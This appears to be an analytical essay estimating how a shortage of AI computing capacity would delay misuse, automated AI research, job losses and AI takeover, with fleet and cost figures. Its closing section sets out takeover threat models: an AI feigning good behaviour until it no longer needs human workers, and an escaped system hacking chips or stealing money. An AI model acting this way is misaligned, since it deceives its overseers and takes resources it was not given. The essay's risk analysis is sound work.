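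The number of copies matters more to attackers who want many victims at once. If each attempt needs one stream, ten thousand simultaneous attempts would cost about $1.7 million. They would use 0.6% of the 1.7 million streams that the example developer could run, or 7% of the 140,000 it could run with the longest inputs. A developer short of chips could still supply ten thousand streams. It would also have a good chance of noticing the attempts, so its monitoring would protect people better than the shortage would.

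Larger physical and economic effects need many copies of an AI. Replacing a big share of office workers would take millions of copies working for months, and building factories would take machines and people as well. A shortage of computing capacity slows these changes, even if it doesn't hinder an individual break-in.

Misuse depends more on when people can get a capable model without safeguards than on a temporary shortage of capacity. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The gap has narrowed since, though AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will match the recent jumps in capability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can copy it and run it on a few rented servers.

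### Shortage for customers, plenty for research

A developer that limits customers' use of a model can still let its own researchers run as many copies as they want. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning building AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep its research supplied with computing capacity when chips are scarce.

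Anthropic protected its research computing in the first half of 2026, when more than half of its spending on computing power went to research while subscribers ran into limits. OpenAI's research share fell to about half in 2025 from a higher level in 2024, according to Epoch AI. But its fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million in 2025, so a half share for research would be more than twice the entire fleet at the end of 2024.

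OpenAI expects to spend nearly $440 billion just on training new models by the end of the decade, according to projections summarized by The Decoder.

Much of this capacity is flexible. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small share of three AI companies' spending on computing power for research and development. A developer can cut back or postpone many of the smaller experiments to run copies of a new model.

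The example developer's whole fleet could do the work of 650,000 to 6.5 million people on tasks the model can handle. Suppose the developer splits its fleet evenly between customers and research, and gives a tenth of the research chips to copies of the model that work as researchers. Those copies would do the work of about 33,000 to 325,000 people. If the new model needed 100 times as much thinking, the range would fall to between 330 and 3,300. A workforce of 330 would be hard to notice, but one of 3,300 would probably rival the research staff of a leading developer.

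AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, though. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* calls the total computing capacity used for research and development a crucial ingredient in better models. Suppose, as an illustration, that labor and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labor × experiments).

If the copies multiply labor by 100 and take a tenth of the chips that ran experiments, output still rises by a factor of √(100 × 0.9), or about 9.5. This assumes that labor can partly substitute for experiments. If it can't, the extra labor adds almost nothing. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

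The copies could also get more useful work from their chips. Epoch notes that research hardware tends to do less useful work than hardware in a final training run, because experiments fail, need debugging or leave gaps between runs. Copies that run around the clock might shorten those interruptions.

A developer can't move all the chips that serve its customers to research. Some customers use its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control that capacity. Sales also fund the research, so a surge in demand could lead the developer to move chips from research to customers. In the earlier example of a company with 30% of its fleet serving customers, a model three months ahead of the trend would take up about a third of the research chips if the company met all the demand. With the fleet growing 2.6-fold a year,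 research would have as many chips as before in about five months.

Heavy internal use would also make the danger harder to see. Ord warns that if developers use inference mainly to train better models, policymakers may know less about what the best systems can do. Officials could conclude from a product's scarcity and high price that they had plenty of time, while the company was already using copies of it to help build its successor.

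### What the next jump would find

A shortage raises prices, which encourages companies to build more capacity. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic signed a long series of contracts after it ran short in the spring. A shortage now could therefore let companies run more copies of the next strong model, which would increase the danger if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not.

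But new orders take so long to become running servers that if a second jump came within a year, almost the same number of chips would be available as without the shortage.

If high prices raised the growth of the world's computing power from 2.6-fold to 3-fold a year for two years, the total would end up about a third larger than it would otherwise have been ((3/2.6)² ≈ 1.33). That would be enough to run a third more copies, a modest change compared with the tenfold differences in running cost between models.

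Who has the chips may matter more than how many there are. If the leading developers come to use most of the world's computing power, as Epoch AI thinks they may, they could run a new model on it without renting more. They would probably also have learned from the last shortage and ordered more chips than they expected to need.

### How long each danger would wait

The table gives rough delays for four kinds of danger, assuming that demand stays level after the jump. If demand keeps growing, the shortage could last longer.

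| Danger | Effect of the shortage | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by a few people | Almost none, because they need few copies | Days at most |
| Automated AI research | Slows it only if customers take chips from research | None to five months |
| Wide loss of jobs | Limits how much work AI can take over | Up to seven months for a model three months early; up to 29 months for one a year early |
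| Takeover by an AI system | Slows only methods that need many copies | None, or about as long as for jobs |

The shortage would often delay job losses by less time than it lasts, because it overlaps with other obstacles to adoption. If a bank needs a year to approve a new tool, a chip shortage that ends after seven months causes it no extra delay. Some people would also lose work during the shortage, since even with limited capacity, the model could do some of the work customers want.

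A high running cost could delay job losses for longer than a small fleet would. In the earlier example, a model that thinks 100 times as long spends $4,000 on an hour's work that an engineer would do for $50 to $100. Its cost would have to fall 40- to 80-fold to match the engineer's. If software cut the cost threefold a year and better chips cut it another 1.3-fold, that would take about three years. If the cost fell thirtyfold a year, roughly the fastest decline on a single test, it would take a little over one year.

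Extra time probably helps most with job losses. Workers can retrain and governments can prepare support for people who lose their jobs, and neither has to wait for a scientific breakthrough in controlling AI.

How long a shortage would delay a takeover is the hardest effect to estimate. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity partly because there would be hundreds of millions of copies, and a shortage would postpone that. Byrnes also asked whether there would be enough copies to keep a supply chain going without people. An AI system that still depended on human workers for its chips and electricity would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed those workers. The shortage would then help only if people used the time to discover what the system was planning.

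If the system escaped, the number of chips its developer has would matter much less, because most of the world's AI chips belong to others. The system would have to rent those chips or hack into them. High rents and full data centers might slow it down, though probably not by much if it could steal the money or the access.

One of the people Byrnes was debating replied that a barely human-level system is less likely to escape than a far more capable one. That is a good reason to worry most about automated research, because it could turn the weaker system into the stronger one before the shortage ends. The new system might also need less computing power, so the same chips could run many more copies.
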